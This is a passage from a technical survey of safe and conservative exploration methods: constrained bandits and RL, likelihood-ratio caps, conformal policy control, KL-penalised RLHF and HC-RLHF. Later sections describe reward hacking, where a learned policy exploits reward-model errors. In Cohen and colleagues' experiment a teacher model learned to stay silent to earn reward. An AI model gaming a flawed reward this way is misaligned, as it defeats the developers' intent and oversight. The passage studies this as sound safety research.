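A simpler method would be to follow the reference until the surplus reward over the requirement covers the worst possible losses of a standard learner, then explore freely. This multiplies the regret bound by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 when $\alpha=0.1$ and $\mu_0=0.5$. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the bound, which matters less as $n$ grows. Wu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every algorithm has regret at least proportional to $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, even if it must meet the requirement only in the final round.

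The constrained learner loses less reward when the reference is already good, because each round spent on the reference gives up only the difference between its reward and the best action's. In a simulation where the reference earned 0.5, the best action 0.6 and three others 0.4, Conservative UCB with $\alpha=0.1$ eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained learner.

In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extend the rule to problems where the best action depends on the situation, such as choosing an advertisement for each visitor. They assume that expected reward is a linear function of an action's features, so each trial also gives information about similar actions. The number of rounds in which the learner uses the reference is then bounded by a constant, however long learning lasts. If the learner must also estimate the reference's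 rewards, the loss from being conservative is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha^2$.

The simulation had 100 actions and ran for 40,000 rounds, with the tenth-best action as the reference. The algorithm met the requirement at every $\alpha$ tested. The unconstrained version violated the requirement in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

Meeting the requirement may take less caution than these rules apply. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that knew the true expected totals. Its regret almost matched the unconstrained learner's, so most of the ordinary version's delay comes from loose lower bounds. Their algorithm adds up the rewards received, subtracts an allowance for luck, and picks the most promising action that passes the test.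 Its regret bound is of the same order as Conservative UCB's, and it did better in experiments on synthetic and real-world problems. They also consider checking the total only at set times, such as every few days, which lets the learner explore more, but its total may fall below the required share between checks.

All these guarantees concern expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards actually received. Its reference earns a known constant amount, so the learner can always compute the exact total it has to reach. Wu and colleagues use a similar constraint for rewards that an adversary chooses between 0 and 1. Their learner experiments only if its total would still be high enough after a reward of zero, and the regret added by the constraint rises to the order of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$.

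### When an action changes what comes next

In a sequential problem, going back to the reference policy may not rebuild the budget. A shop manager who experiments by ordering too little starts the next month with empty shelves, and the usual ordering rule then earns less than it would have with normal stock. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, look for a form of the guarantee that accounts for this.

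A guarantee on realised rewards is impossible here, because even the best policy can earn little by chance. Suppose the learner and the reference follow the same policy, which earns 1 or 0 with equal probability at each step. After one step, there is a 25% chance that the learner has earned 0 and the reference 1, which violates the requirement for any $\alpha$ below 1. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps.

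Comparing long-run averages would also be unsuitable, since a policy used for a short time may earn much less than its long-run average. Another candidate is the learner's expected total over every way that learning might have gone. But the learner sees only one history and can't estimate this accurately. Garcelon and colleagues instead take the sequence of policies that the learner has used, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t$, and ask what it would earn on average:

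$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i\,\Big|\,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\Big]\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i\,\Big|\,\pi_0\Big]\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

The guarantee on performance relative to the reference must hold with high probability. The CUCRL2 algorithm divides learning into stretches. Before each one, it finds the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable model consistent with the data. It then calculates worst-case rewards for this policy and for the earlier ones. If the total is high enough, it uses the new policy; otherwise, it follows the reference until the next check.

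CUCRL2's regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, like that of the unconstrained algorithm, but the time spent on the reference may grow at the same rate, which is much faster than in bandits. The bound assumes that every policy can get from any state to any other, and it increases with the longest average time any policy takes to do so. In problems that restart after a fixed number of steps, the number of episodes spent on the reference grows only logarithmically.

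In a simulated shop that can hold six items, the reference rule earned a long-run average of 0.565 per step, and the best policy earned 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 always met its requirement, while the unconstrained algorithm often violated its own in the first 15,000 steps. But with a reference this good, even a small $\alpha$ allows a large loss relative to the possible gain. At $\alpha=0.1$, the learner may lose up to 0.057 per step while it learns, and the best policy would gain only 0.038.

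### A floor for every episode

A requirement on the running total permits a terrible episode after enough good ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by requiring every episode's policy to have an expected return no more than $\kappa$ below the reference's. Good earlier episodes can't make up for a policy that falls short.

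The StepMix algorithm mixes the reference policy with an optimistic policy by averaging their action probabilities in each state. The simplest kind of mixture, which chooses one of the two policies at random before each episode, shows why this helps. Suppose the reference earns an expected return of 10, the required minimum is 9, and the optimistic policy might earn as little as 4. Using the optimistic policy with a probability of one sixth keeps the expected return at 9 or more. Once there is enough data to establish that it earns at least 8, the probability can rise to one half.

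Let $H$ be the number of steps per episode, $S$ and $A$ the numbers of states and actions, $K$ the number of episodes, and $\Delta_0$ the gap between the best return and the reference's. Ignoring logarithms, the regret of StepMix is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+\frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa^2}.$$

The term that grows with $K$ matches the best possible rate without any constraint. The constraint adds a fixed amount, which quadruples when $\kappa$ is halved. Li and colleagues compare this with a known lower bound for the looser requirement on running totals, where the added amount has $\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)$ in the denominator instead of $\kappa^2$.

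They argue that a floor on each episode could keep a robot from being damaged while it learns to walk. But the floor applies to the expected return, so a single run can still end in a fall. In the coin-toss example, one episode in six uses a policy that might earn 4.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the requirement to each round, where the expected reward must be at least $(1-\alpha)r_0$ and $r_0$ is the reference's expected reward in that round. A completely unknown action can't meet this requirement, but one that closely resembles the reference's action can. If expected reward is linear in an action's features and the coefficient vector has length at most $B$, then changing the features by a distance $z$ changes the expected reward by at most $Bz$. Any action whose features are within $\alpha r_0/B$ of the reference's is therefore acceptable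 from the start.

### Exploring within a safety limit

For harm, the room to explore is the margin $m=d-J_C(\pi_0)$ between the safety limit $d$ and the reference policy's cost $J_C(\pi_0)$. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how a learner can use this margin without ever exceeding the limit. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, is given the reference policy and its cost, but not the transition probabilities, rewards or costs of individual actions. Before each episode, it does the following:

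1. Estimate the transitions, rewards and costs from the data so far.
2. Raise each cost estimate by an allowance for error that shrinks as the action's count grows. Raise each reward estimate too, by a larger amount.
3. Calculate the reference's cost from the raised estimates. If it is at least halfway from the true cost to the limit, use the reference.
4. Otherwise, use a linear program to find the policy with the highest raised return among those whose raised cost is within the limit.

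The raised costs keep the learner away from policies that might break the limit, but they also discourage it from trying rare actions. The reward bonus offsets this, and it must grow as the margin shrinks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the reference for very long periods. The allowances that OptPess-LP adds to its cost estimates explain why. In one of the paper's tasks, the learner streams media through a buffer that holds up to 20 packets, in episodes of 10 steps. It may use a fast but costly service 5 times per episode on average, and the reference uses it once on average. OptPess-LP raises each cost estimate by $(1+HS)\sqrt{Z/N}$, where $N$ is the action's count at that step and $Z$ is a logarithmic factor. With $H=10$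 steps and $S=21$ states, $1+HS$ is 211. The learner can leave the reference only when these allowances add up to less than about 2 over the episode. With $\delta=0.05$, this takes at least 36 million episodes, even if the reference always visits the same state at each step.

DOPE also follows the reference for an opening phase. It then chooses a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. Bura and colleagues prove that this is still safe, because the allowance added to the costs covers the difference between the favourable transitions and the true ones. The favourable transitions let more policies pass the test, so the learner explores sooner.

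In averages over 20 runs on the streaming task and on a small three-state problem, DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, and DOPE had much lower regret than OptPess-LP. An algorithm without the pessimistic costs learned faster but clearly broke the limit.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) tightens the allowances for both costs and rewards, which reduces DOPE's bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$. The table leaves out logarithms and, for the three methods with a cost limit, terms that grow more slowly with $K$.

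| Method | What it protects in every episode | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | cost within the limit | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}\,/\,m$ |
| DOPE | cost within the limit | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}\,/\,m$ |
| 2024 improvement | cost within the limit | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}\,/\,m$ |
| StepMix | return above the floor | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}+H^3SA\Delta_0/\kappa^2$ |

Caution adds a fixed amount to StepMix's total performance loss. For the other three methods, the loss includes a growing term divided by the margin, so a small margin still adds to the loss after many episodes.

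### What happens as the margin shrinks

Halving the margin $m$ doubles the three bounds for cost limits and quadruples the guaranteed length of DOPE's opening phase, which is on the order of $S^2AH^4/m^2$ episodes. As the margin approaches zero, the bounds and this length grow without limit.

Better algorithms can't remove the problem entirely. If the reference's cost equals the limit and the learner knows nothing about the other actions, any of them might exceed the limit. The lower bound for running totals of return also goes to infinity as $\kappa$ approaches zero.

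The bounds can still predict regret poorly when margins are moderate. When Bura and colleagues tried different references, those with costs closer to the limit led to slightly lower regret, although the bound is higher for them. These references probably collected more reward during the opening phase.

Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that knows a strictly safe policy exists and how much harm it does, but not which policy it is. Their second algorithm can exceed the limit on harm, but the total excess has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of episodes. Safer episodes offset more harmful ones in this total, so it can understate the harm from unsafe episodes.

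### Exploration spends the margin

If the learner must do no more expected harm than the reference throughout learning, the designer has to set the limit at the reference's level of harm, which leaves no margin for experiments. A higher limit gives the learner room to experiment but allows extra harm. In the corridor example, the reference causes 2 collisions per 1,000 passages. With a limit of 5 per 1,000, the expected number of collisions over 100,000 passages of learning could reach 500, compared with 200 under the reference.

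The learner doesn't end up with a dominating policy either. As it gathers data, its results approach those of the best policy under the limit, which has a return of 9 but a cost of 5, above the reference's 2. The designer can then use the learned model to solve the problem again with a cost limit of 2, which gives a return of 7.75 if the model is accurate. So these methods keep harm within a limit during learning, but they may produce a dominating policy only after the designer changes the limit and runs a separate test.

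A designer who knows a safer policy can instead start the learner from it and accept a lower return. A policy that goes slowly when the corridor is clear and takes the detour when it is crowded has a cost of 1. If the learner starts from this policy with a limit of 2, it has a margin of 1 and never exceeds the reference's expected cost. But the starting policy earns 5.5 points, while the reference earns 6, and some of the policies tried later may earn even less.

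To start with a margin on both performance and safety, a designer must already have found a policy that is strictly better than the reference on both.

### Small steps in continuous tasks

The bounds for sequential problems assume a finite number of states, so they don't directly cover tasks like controlling a helicopter or a walking robot. García and Fernández introduced an early method for such tasks, PI-SRL, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. It first builds a memory of situations and actions by imitating the safe baseline. In situations close to remembered ones, it makes small random changes to the remembered actions and keeps those that improve results. In unfamiliar situations, it returns to the baseline's action. Larger changes can find improvements faster but cause more failures, so their size plays a role similar to the margin's. The method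 doesn't guarantee that the learner stays as safe as the baseline.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the combination of optimism and pessimism to continuous tasks. It learns a model with uncertainty estimates and explores where the uncertainty is greatest, using only policies that stay within the safety limit even under the model's pessimistic predictions. The paper proves that the limit holds during learning if the dynamics and costs are sufficiently regular and the learner starts with a safe policy. A practical version learns from camera images with neural networks, for which the proof's assumptions are hard to verify. The limit applies to average cost rather than to each run, as in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

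## Limiting how far a new policy may move from the reference

To explore within a safety limit, a learner needs estimates of the harm each action might cause. A designer without such estimates can instead keep the new policy's action probabilities close to the reference's. If the reference rarely causes harm, a policy that behaves almost the same way will rarely cause harm either, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

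### How closeness limits harm

The likelihood ratio of an action, $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s)$, compares how often the new policy and the reference take it. Suppose no ratio exceeds a cap $c$. For a single decision with a cost that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\,C\right]\le c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[C].$$

For example, a system that answers medical questions might give a dangerous answer 1% of the time. With a cap of 3, a new version can at most triple the probability of each dangerous answer, so it gives one at most 3% of the time.

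The cap limits how much worse the new policy can be than the reference, but doesn't make it better. A copy of the reference satisfies any cap of 1 or more. How well the cap protects return also depends on how good the reference is. With a cap of 3, no answer can become more than three times as likely as it was under the reference. If 90% of the reference's answers are helpful, the unhelpful share can grow from 10% to at most 30%, so at least 70% of the new policy's answers are helpful. If only 60% of the reference's answers are helpful, the same cap allows every new answer to be unhelpful.

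When a task takes several decisions, the ratios multiply. A cap of 3 on each of ten decisions allows a ratio of up to 59,049 for the whole run. To keep the whole run's ratio within 3, the designer would have to cap each decision's ratio at about 1.12.

Many methods limit an average instead, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

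The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Capping the ratio at 3 keeps the divergence at or below $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats, but some ratios can still exceed 3 if only the divergence is limited to 1.1 nats. The table shows how far each limit lets a 1% probability of harm grow.

| Limit on the new policy | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 3 | 3% |
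| KL divergence of 0.013 nats | 3% |
| KL divergence of 0.1 nats | 8% |
| KL divergence of 1.1 nats | 38% |

A KL limit prevents the new policy from taking actions that the reference never takes, because giving such an action any probability makes the divergence infinite. A 5% limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would still let the new policy take such an action 5% of the time. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. If the reward is wrong, these may be the actions the limit was meant to prevent.

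### Choosing the cap from data

A designer usually knows how much harm is acceptable, but not which cap will achieve it. Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, finds the cap from the reference's records. It requires a reference whose expected loss is at most the tolerance $\alpha$, and it works as follows:

1. Run the reference, record its actions and losses, and set some records aside for calibration.
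2. Train an optimised policy $\pi_t$ by any method.
3. Construct a series of policies between the reference and $\pi_t$.
4. Starting with the most cautious, estimate each policy's risk from the calibration records, and stop at the first whose estimate exceeds $\alpha$.
5. Deploy the last policy that passed.

The intermediate policies are

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)=\frac{\min\{\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}}{\psi(\beta)},$$

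where $x$ is the situation and $\psi(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small $\beta$ gives the reference, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

In an invented example, the reference takes actions A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the optimised policy takes them with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Only C is harmful, with a loss of 1. The last column gives the method's risk estimate from 1,000 calibration records in which each action appears exactly as often as expected.

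| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 30% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 54% | 6% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| 30 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 32.0% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the search stops at $\beta=3$ and deploys the policy with $\beta=1$.

The table also shows that rescaling can raise the likelihood ratio above $\beta$, up to a cap of $\beta/\psi(\beta)$. With $\beta=3$, clipping leaves half of the total probability and rescaling doubles what remains, so the harmful action becomes six times as likely as under the reference. To keep harm at 3% by the simple inequality, the designer would need $\beta\approx0.86$. The calibration step accounts for rescaling because it uses the rescaled probabilities.

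### Correcting for the choice of policy

Choosing the most aggressive policy that looks safe favours policies whose risk appears lower in the records than it really is. Conformal policy control counters this in two ways. It accepts a policy only if all the more cautious ones also passed, so an aggressive policy can't be accepted just because its own estimate happens to be low. It also adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss $B$ and the largest weight any action could have, which is why the estimates in the table are higher than the true rates of harm.

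The imaginary record affects the estimate more when data are scarce. With 100 records in the same proportions, the estimate for $\beta=1$ rises to 6.5%, so the search stops there and keeps the reference.

Earlier conformal methods assumed that moving the control setting in one direction could never raise the loss. This assumption fails here, because the setting changes which actions the policy takes, and the resulting harm can rise and fall. Prinster and colleagues replace it with a condition on stability. Their theorem bounds the expected loss of the deployed policy by

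$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when the calibration leaves out one record instead of another. With a tolerance of 5%, a maximum loss of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the bound is almost 6%.

The theorem assumes exact weights, which require summing over every possible order of the records. The experiments use a faster approximation and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. The guarantee is also an average over situations and calibration sets, so a particular patient may face a higher risk. It can fail if the kinds of question change after calibration.

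At deployment, the system can draw an action from the optimised policy and accept it with probability $\min\{1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_t\}$, drawing again after each rejection. This avoids calculating the probability of every possible action, which would be impractical for sentences or proteins. With $\beta=3$ in the example, the system always accepts A, accepts B 54% of the time and C 10% of the time. Overall, it accepts half of its draws. The system could also draw from the reference, using a different acceptance rule, but in this example it would accept only one draw in six. It can serve users with different tolerances without retraining the policies.

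### Setting the tolerance to the reference's own risk

For a new policy to be as safe as the reference, $\alpha$ must equal the reference's own risk, which is 1% in the example. With 1,000 records, the reference itself passes the check only if at most nine contain harm, because the imaginary record counts as one more harmful record. On average, ten records contain harm, so the reference fails in about 54% of data sets. When it fails, the system keeps using the reference.

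In the other 46%, the records understate the harm, and the search can move away from the reference. If only five records contain harm, the search can accept a policy that causes harm about 1.7% of the time. In this example every departure from the reference raises the risk, so the average over all data sets would be above 1%. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the search finds an acceptable $\beta$ in virtually every data set. A margin between the tolerance and the reference's risk is therefore almost as important here as for exploration.

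The method doesn't check return either. Suppose A earns 1 point, C earns 8 and B earns nothing, but the training process overestimated B. The reference then averages 0.98 points and the optimised policy 2.6. At a tolerance of 5%, the search selects a policy that averages 0.93 points and causes more than three times as much harm as the reference. This policy meets the user's tolerance even though the reference dominates it. A designer who wants the new policy to dominate the reference must add a separate test of return.

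### Where caution improved the results

Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The first tests, without a cap on likelihood ratios, their statistical method for losses that can rise and fall. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from a collection of four medical benchmarks, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and the method removed claims below a confidence threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can increase this share: if one of four claims is false and the threshold removes two true ones, the share rises from 25% to 50%.

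Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the share of false claims at or below each of 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%. It also retained at least as many true claims as the two competing methods, and often many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so any errors it made affect these results.

The second experiment uses the ratio cap. A learner started with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time, to improve its predictions. The datasets covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending, and each had between 1,503 and 33,005 records. The researchers made unusual records more likely to be infeasible and set the tolerance for infeasible choices at 20%. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at that target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap, perhaps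 partly because the researchers gave infeasible records noisier measurements.

In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, a simplified version of designing biological molecules. Some neighbouring pairs of symbols made a sequence infeasible. The reference model was trained on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then optimised over 20 further rounds of training. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals soon became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. This is good evidence that caution can help a search, but "moderate" risk here means that most proposals may fail, which would be unacceptable if a failure injured someone.

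An appendix also compares the method with a standard optimiser on a two-dimensional problem. With a tolerance of 40%, the controlled version stayed below the target at all three optimiser settings, while the uncontrolled version exceeded it. Rewards were similar or slightly higher with control.

### The usual penalty in language models

Developers of language models usually charge a price for leaving the reference instead of setting a cap. They first train a model on examples of good responses, and this model becomes the reference $\pi_0$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of responses, and a reward model $r$ learns to predict their preferences. The final stage maximises

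$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, responses tend to deteriorate as the model exploits errors in the learned reward.

If training could solve this problem exactly, the result would be

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the reference gives some harmful response 0.1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above all the others. With $\lambda=1$, the response's probability under the new policy rises to only 0.27%, but with $\lambda=0.1$ it rises to 96%. The penalty doesn't measure harm, so a large enough error in the reward can outweigh it.

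### High-confidence safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) keeps this penalty and adds a separate safety requirement. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then limits the average harmfulness. HC-RLHF also tests the resulting policy on prompts it didn't use for training.

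The candidate step maximises helpfulness, less the penalty for leaving the reference, while keeping a pessimistic estimate of harm within the limit $\tau$:

$$\text{average cost}+K(\delta)\times\text{standard deviation of cost}\ \le\ \tau.$$

The factor $K(\delta)$ grows when the user allows a smaller probability of error $\delta$ or when there is less data. With $\delta=0.1$, batches of 64 responses and 4,000 test prompts, the researchers' formula would add about 0.69 standard deviations. This addition makes the candidate more likely to pass the later test and compensates for training having already used the same prompts many times.

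The safety test applies high-confidence policy improvement to harm. The cost model scores the candidate's answers to the reserved prompts, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. Otherwise the developer may go back to the starting model, although that model may exceed the limit too. The theorem states that the algorithm returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit with probability at most $\delta$, provided that the average cost is normally distributed and users send the same kinds of prompt as in the test.

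The theorem concerns harm as the cost model scores it, and the scale of those scores is arbitrary. The cost model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked one as more harmful:

$$\Pr(y^+\text{ is more harmful than }y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-)]}}.$$

This formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the same judgments equally well but could push a safe model over a limit of zero. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. Comparing a model's cost with the starting model's cost on the same prompts would avoid this problem, because any constant added to every cost would cancel.

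### Compliance with a limit or dominance over the starting model

Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare responses to 100 new prompts. The table gives the results for HC-RLHF applied to LLaMA3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

| Compared with | Measure | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Helpfulness | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| Starting model | Harmlessness | 85% | 8% | 7% |
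| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Safe RLHF | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

HC-RLHF's advantage over the starting model is too large to be chance, but its advantage over Safe RLHF in harmlessness could be chance. On a separate set of prompts about topics such as crime, privacy and physical harm, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF to the starting model in 72% of cases and the starting model in 7%.

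These results suggest that the new model was better than its starting point in both respects, but the guarantee covers only the fixed limit, because the safety test doesn't measure helpfulness or the starting model's harm. The comparisons also count how often a response was better but don't measure by how much. A model that was slightly less harmful on 85 prompts but far more harmful on seven could do more harm overall.

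To test for dominance, a developer could have both models answer the same reserved prompts and calculate the differences in reward and cost. The new model would pass if a lower confidence bound on its gain in reward were at least zero and an upper bound on its increase in cost were at most zero. The developer would split the permitted error $\delta$ between the two bounds.

HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model in 30 trials with 1,000 training prompts, a limit of zero and $\delta=0.1$. The true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so these trials show that the candidate step worked but not that the test would catch an unsafe model.

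In single runs with stricter limits and 72,000 training prompts, both methods produced models that met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did so at −9 and −12. One run per limit isn't enough to estimate how often either method would fail.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

People may trust the human writers whose text a language model learned to imitate, but the penalty measures distance from the imitation, not from the writers. Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty can therefore fail to protect. Training the imitation keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{imitation})$ small, and the penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{imitation})$ small, but together they still don't limit $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{people})$.

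Suppose people never take some action, but a policy trained to imitate them takes it 0.5% of the time because the data don't rule it out. The people's policy has a divergence of only 0.005 nats from the imitation policy. A new policy that copies the imitation policy has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people's policy.

Reinforcement learning can then make such an action much more common. If the imitation gives a course of action probability $p$, a policy that always takes that course has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from the imitation. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a policy to always do something that the imitation would do once in 22,026 attempts. A ratio cap of 3 on the whole course of action would allow it at most three times in 22,026 attempts. The cap is much safer in this case, but it leaves less room for improvement.

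### Why more data may not solve the problem

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every policy a computer program could describe. The imitator starts by giving more weight to policies with shorter programs, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people.

1. Take any program that might describe how people act. Change it so that it behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the highest reward.
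2. If the change adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the altered program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.
3. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no earlier observation can change their relative weights.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives a weight of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to pursuing reward. A new policy can switch to this behaviour at a one-time cost of about $\Delta$ bits of divergence, however long it then continues.

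If the change adds 30 bits, for example, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of about one in a billion, so switching adds about 21 nats of divergence. The theorem shows that a policy can stay within such a limit and still earn nearly the highest possible reward, even if no person would ever behave that way. This is dangerous when the reward is flawed and only harmful strategies come close to maximising it.

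How many bits the change needs depends on the description of the reward, the description of the event, and a number that combines the target reward with the probability the imitator gave to everything so far. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this last number is hard to interpret. The theorem's bound is weaker if that number takes many bits to describe.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data makes the imitator more accurate, but simple events that haven't happened yet remain possible. The complexity of the simplest such event grows with experience, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The researchers compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

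Experiments are important because the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will find such a policy, and because real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in written conversations with a student. Mixtral's base model, which is trained to predict text, served as both the reference and the student. A second model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers built a strict limit on total divergence from the reference into the teacher's network because a constant penalty had proved too hard to tune.

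The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. An empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher used most of the allowed divergence to establish this pattern, and continuing it then added little more. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently.

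GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the reference's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one in 82.3%. Each figure has an interval of about ±4 percentage points. The results come from three training runs at each level, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run in which the teacher earned much less reward.

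A policy can have a low average divergence per token and still behave unusually, because most of the divergence can occur at the start, and continuing an unusual pattern then adds little. For example, 20 nats spread over 256 tokens averages only 0.08 nats per token. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. They therefore recommend limiting the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

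The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour to which an imitative model assigns low probability. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, since the high reward for silence isn't what makes it simple. The researchers also didn't measure how often real teachers stay silent in the training data, though they reasonably guess that even one such conversation in 22,000 is implausible. The outcome was poor teaching rather than a catastrophe.

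### An imitator that takes the lowest plausible probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted policy and assigns each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. Here is an invented example with three hypotheses.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
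|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary imitator would sometimes choose C because the second hypothesis gives it some probability. The pessimistic imitator never chooses C, because at least one plausible hypothesis gives it zero probability. Its action probabilities add up to only 90%, and it asks a person for help the other 10% of the time.

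If the true policy is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Each likelihood ratio measured against the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio measured against the people, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{people})\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator}).$$

Limiting the right-hand side therefore also limits the left-hand side, which an ordinary imitation can't ensure. The set has to be large enough to include the true policy with high probability, but a larger set makes the imitator more cautious. If the hypotheses disagree completely, every action gets zero probability and no policy can stay within the limit. The system must then be allowed not to act, ideally by handing the decision to a person.

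Earlier theory shows that requests for help become rare in the long run, but nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities. Also, the inequality protects only against things the trusted people wouldn't do, not against their own mistakes.

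### When staying close is a mistake

A penalty for leaving the reference can also keep the new policy from taking good actions that the reference rarely takes. By the formula for the penalised optimum, a response that the reference gives once in a million attempts needs a reward $13.8\lambda$ higher than the alternatives to reach a probability of 50%. The problem is worse during training. A model that starts from the reference and trains on its own responses would at first produce this response only about once in a million attempts, so training may never reinforce it.

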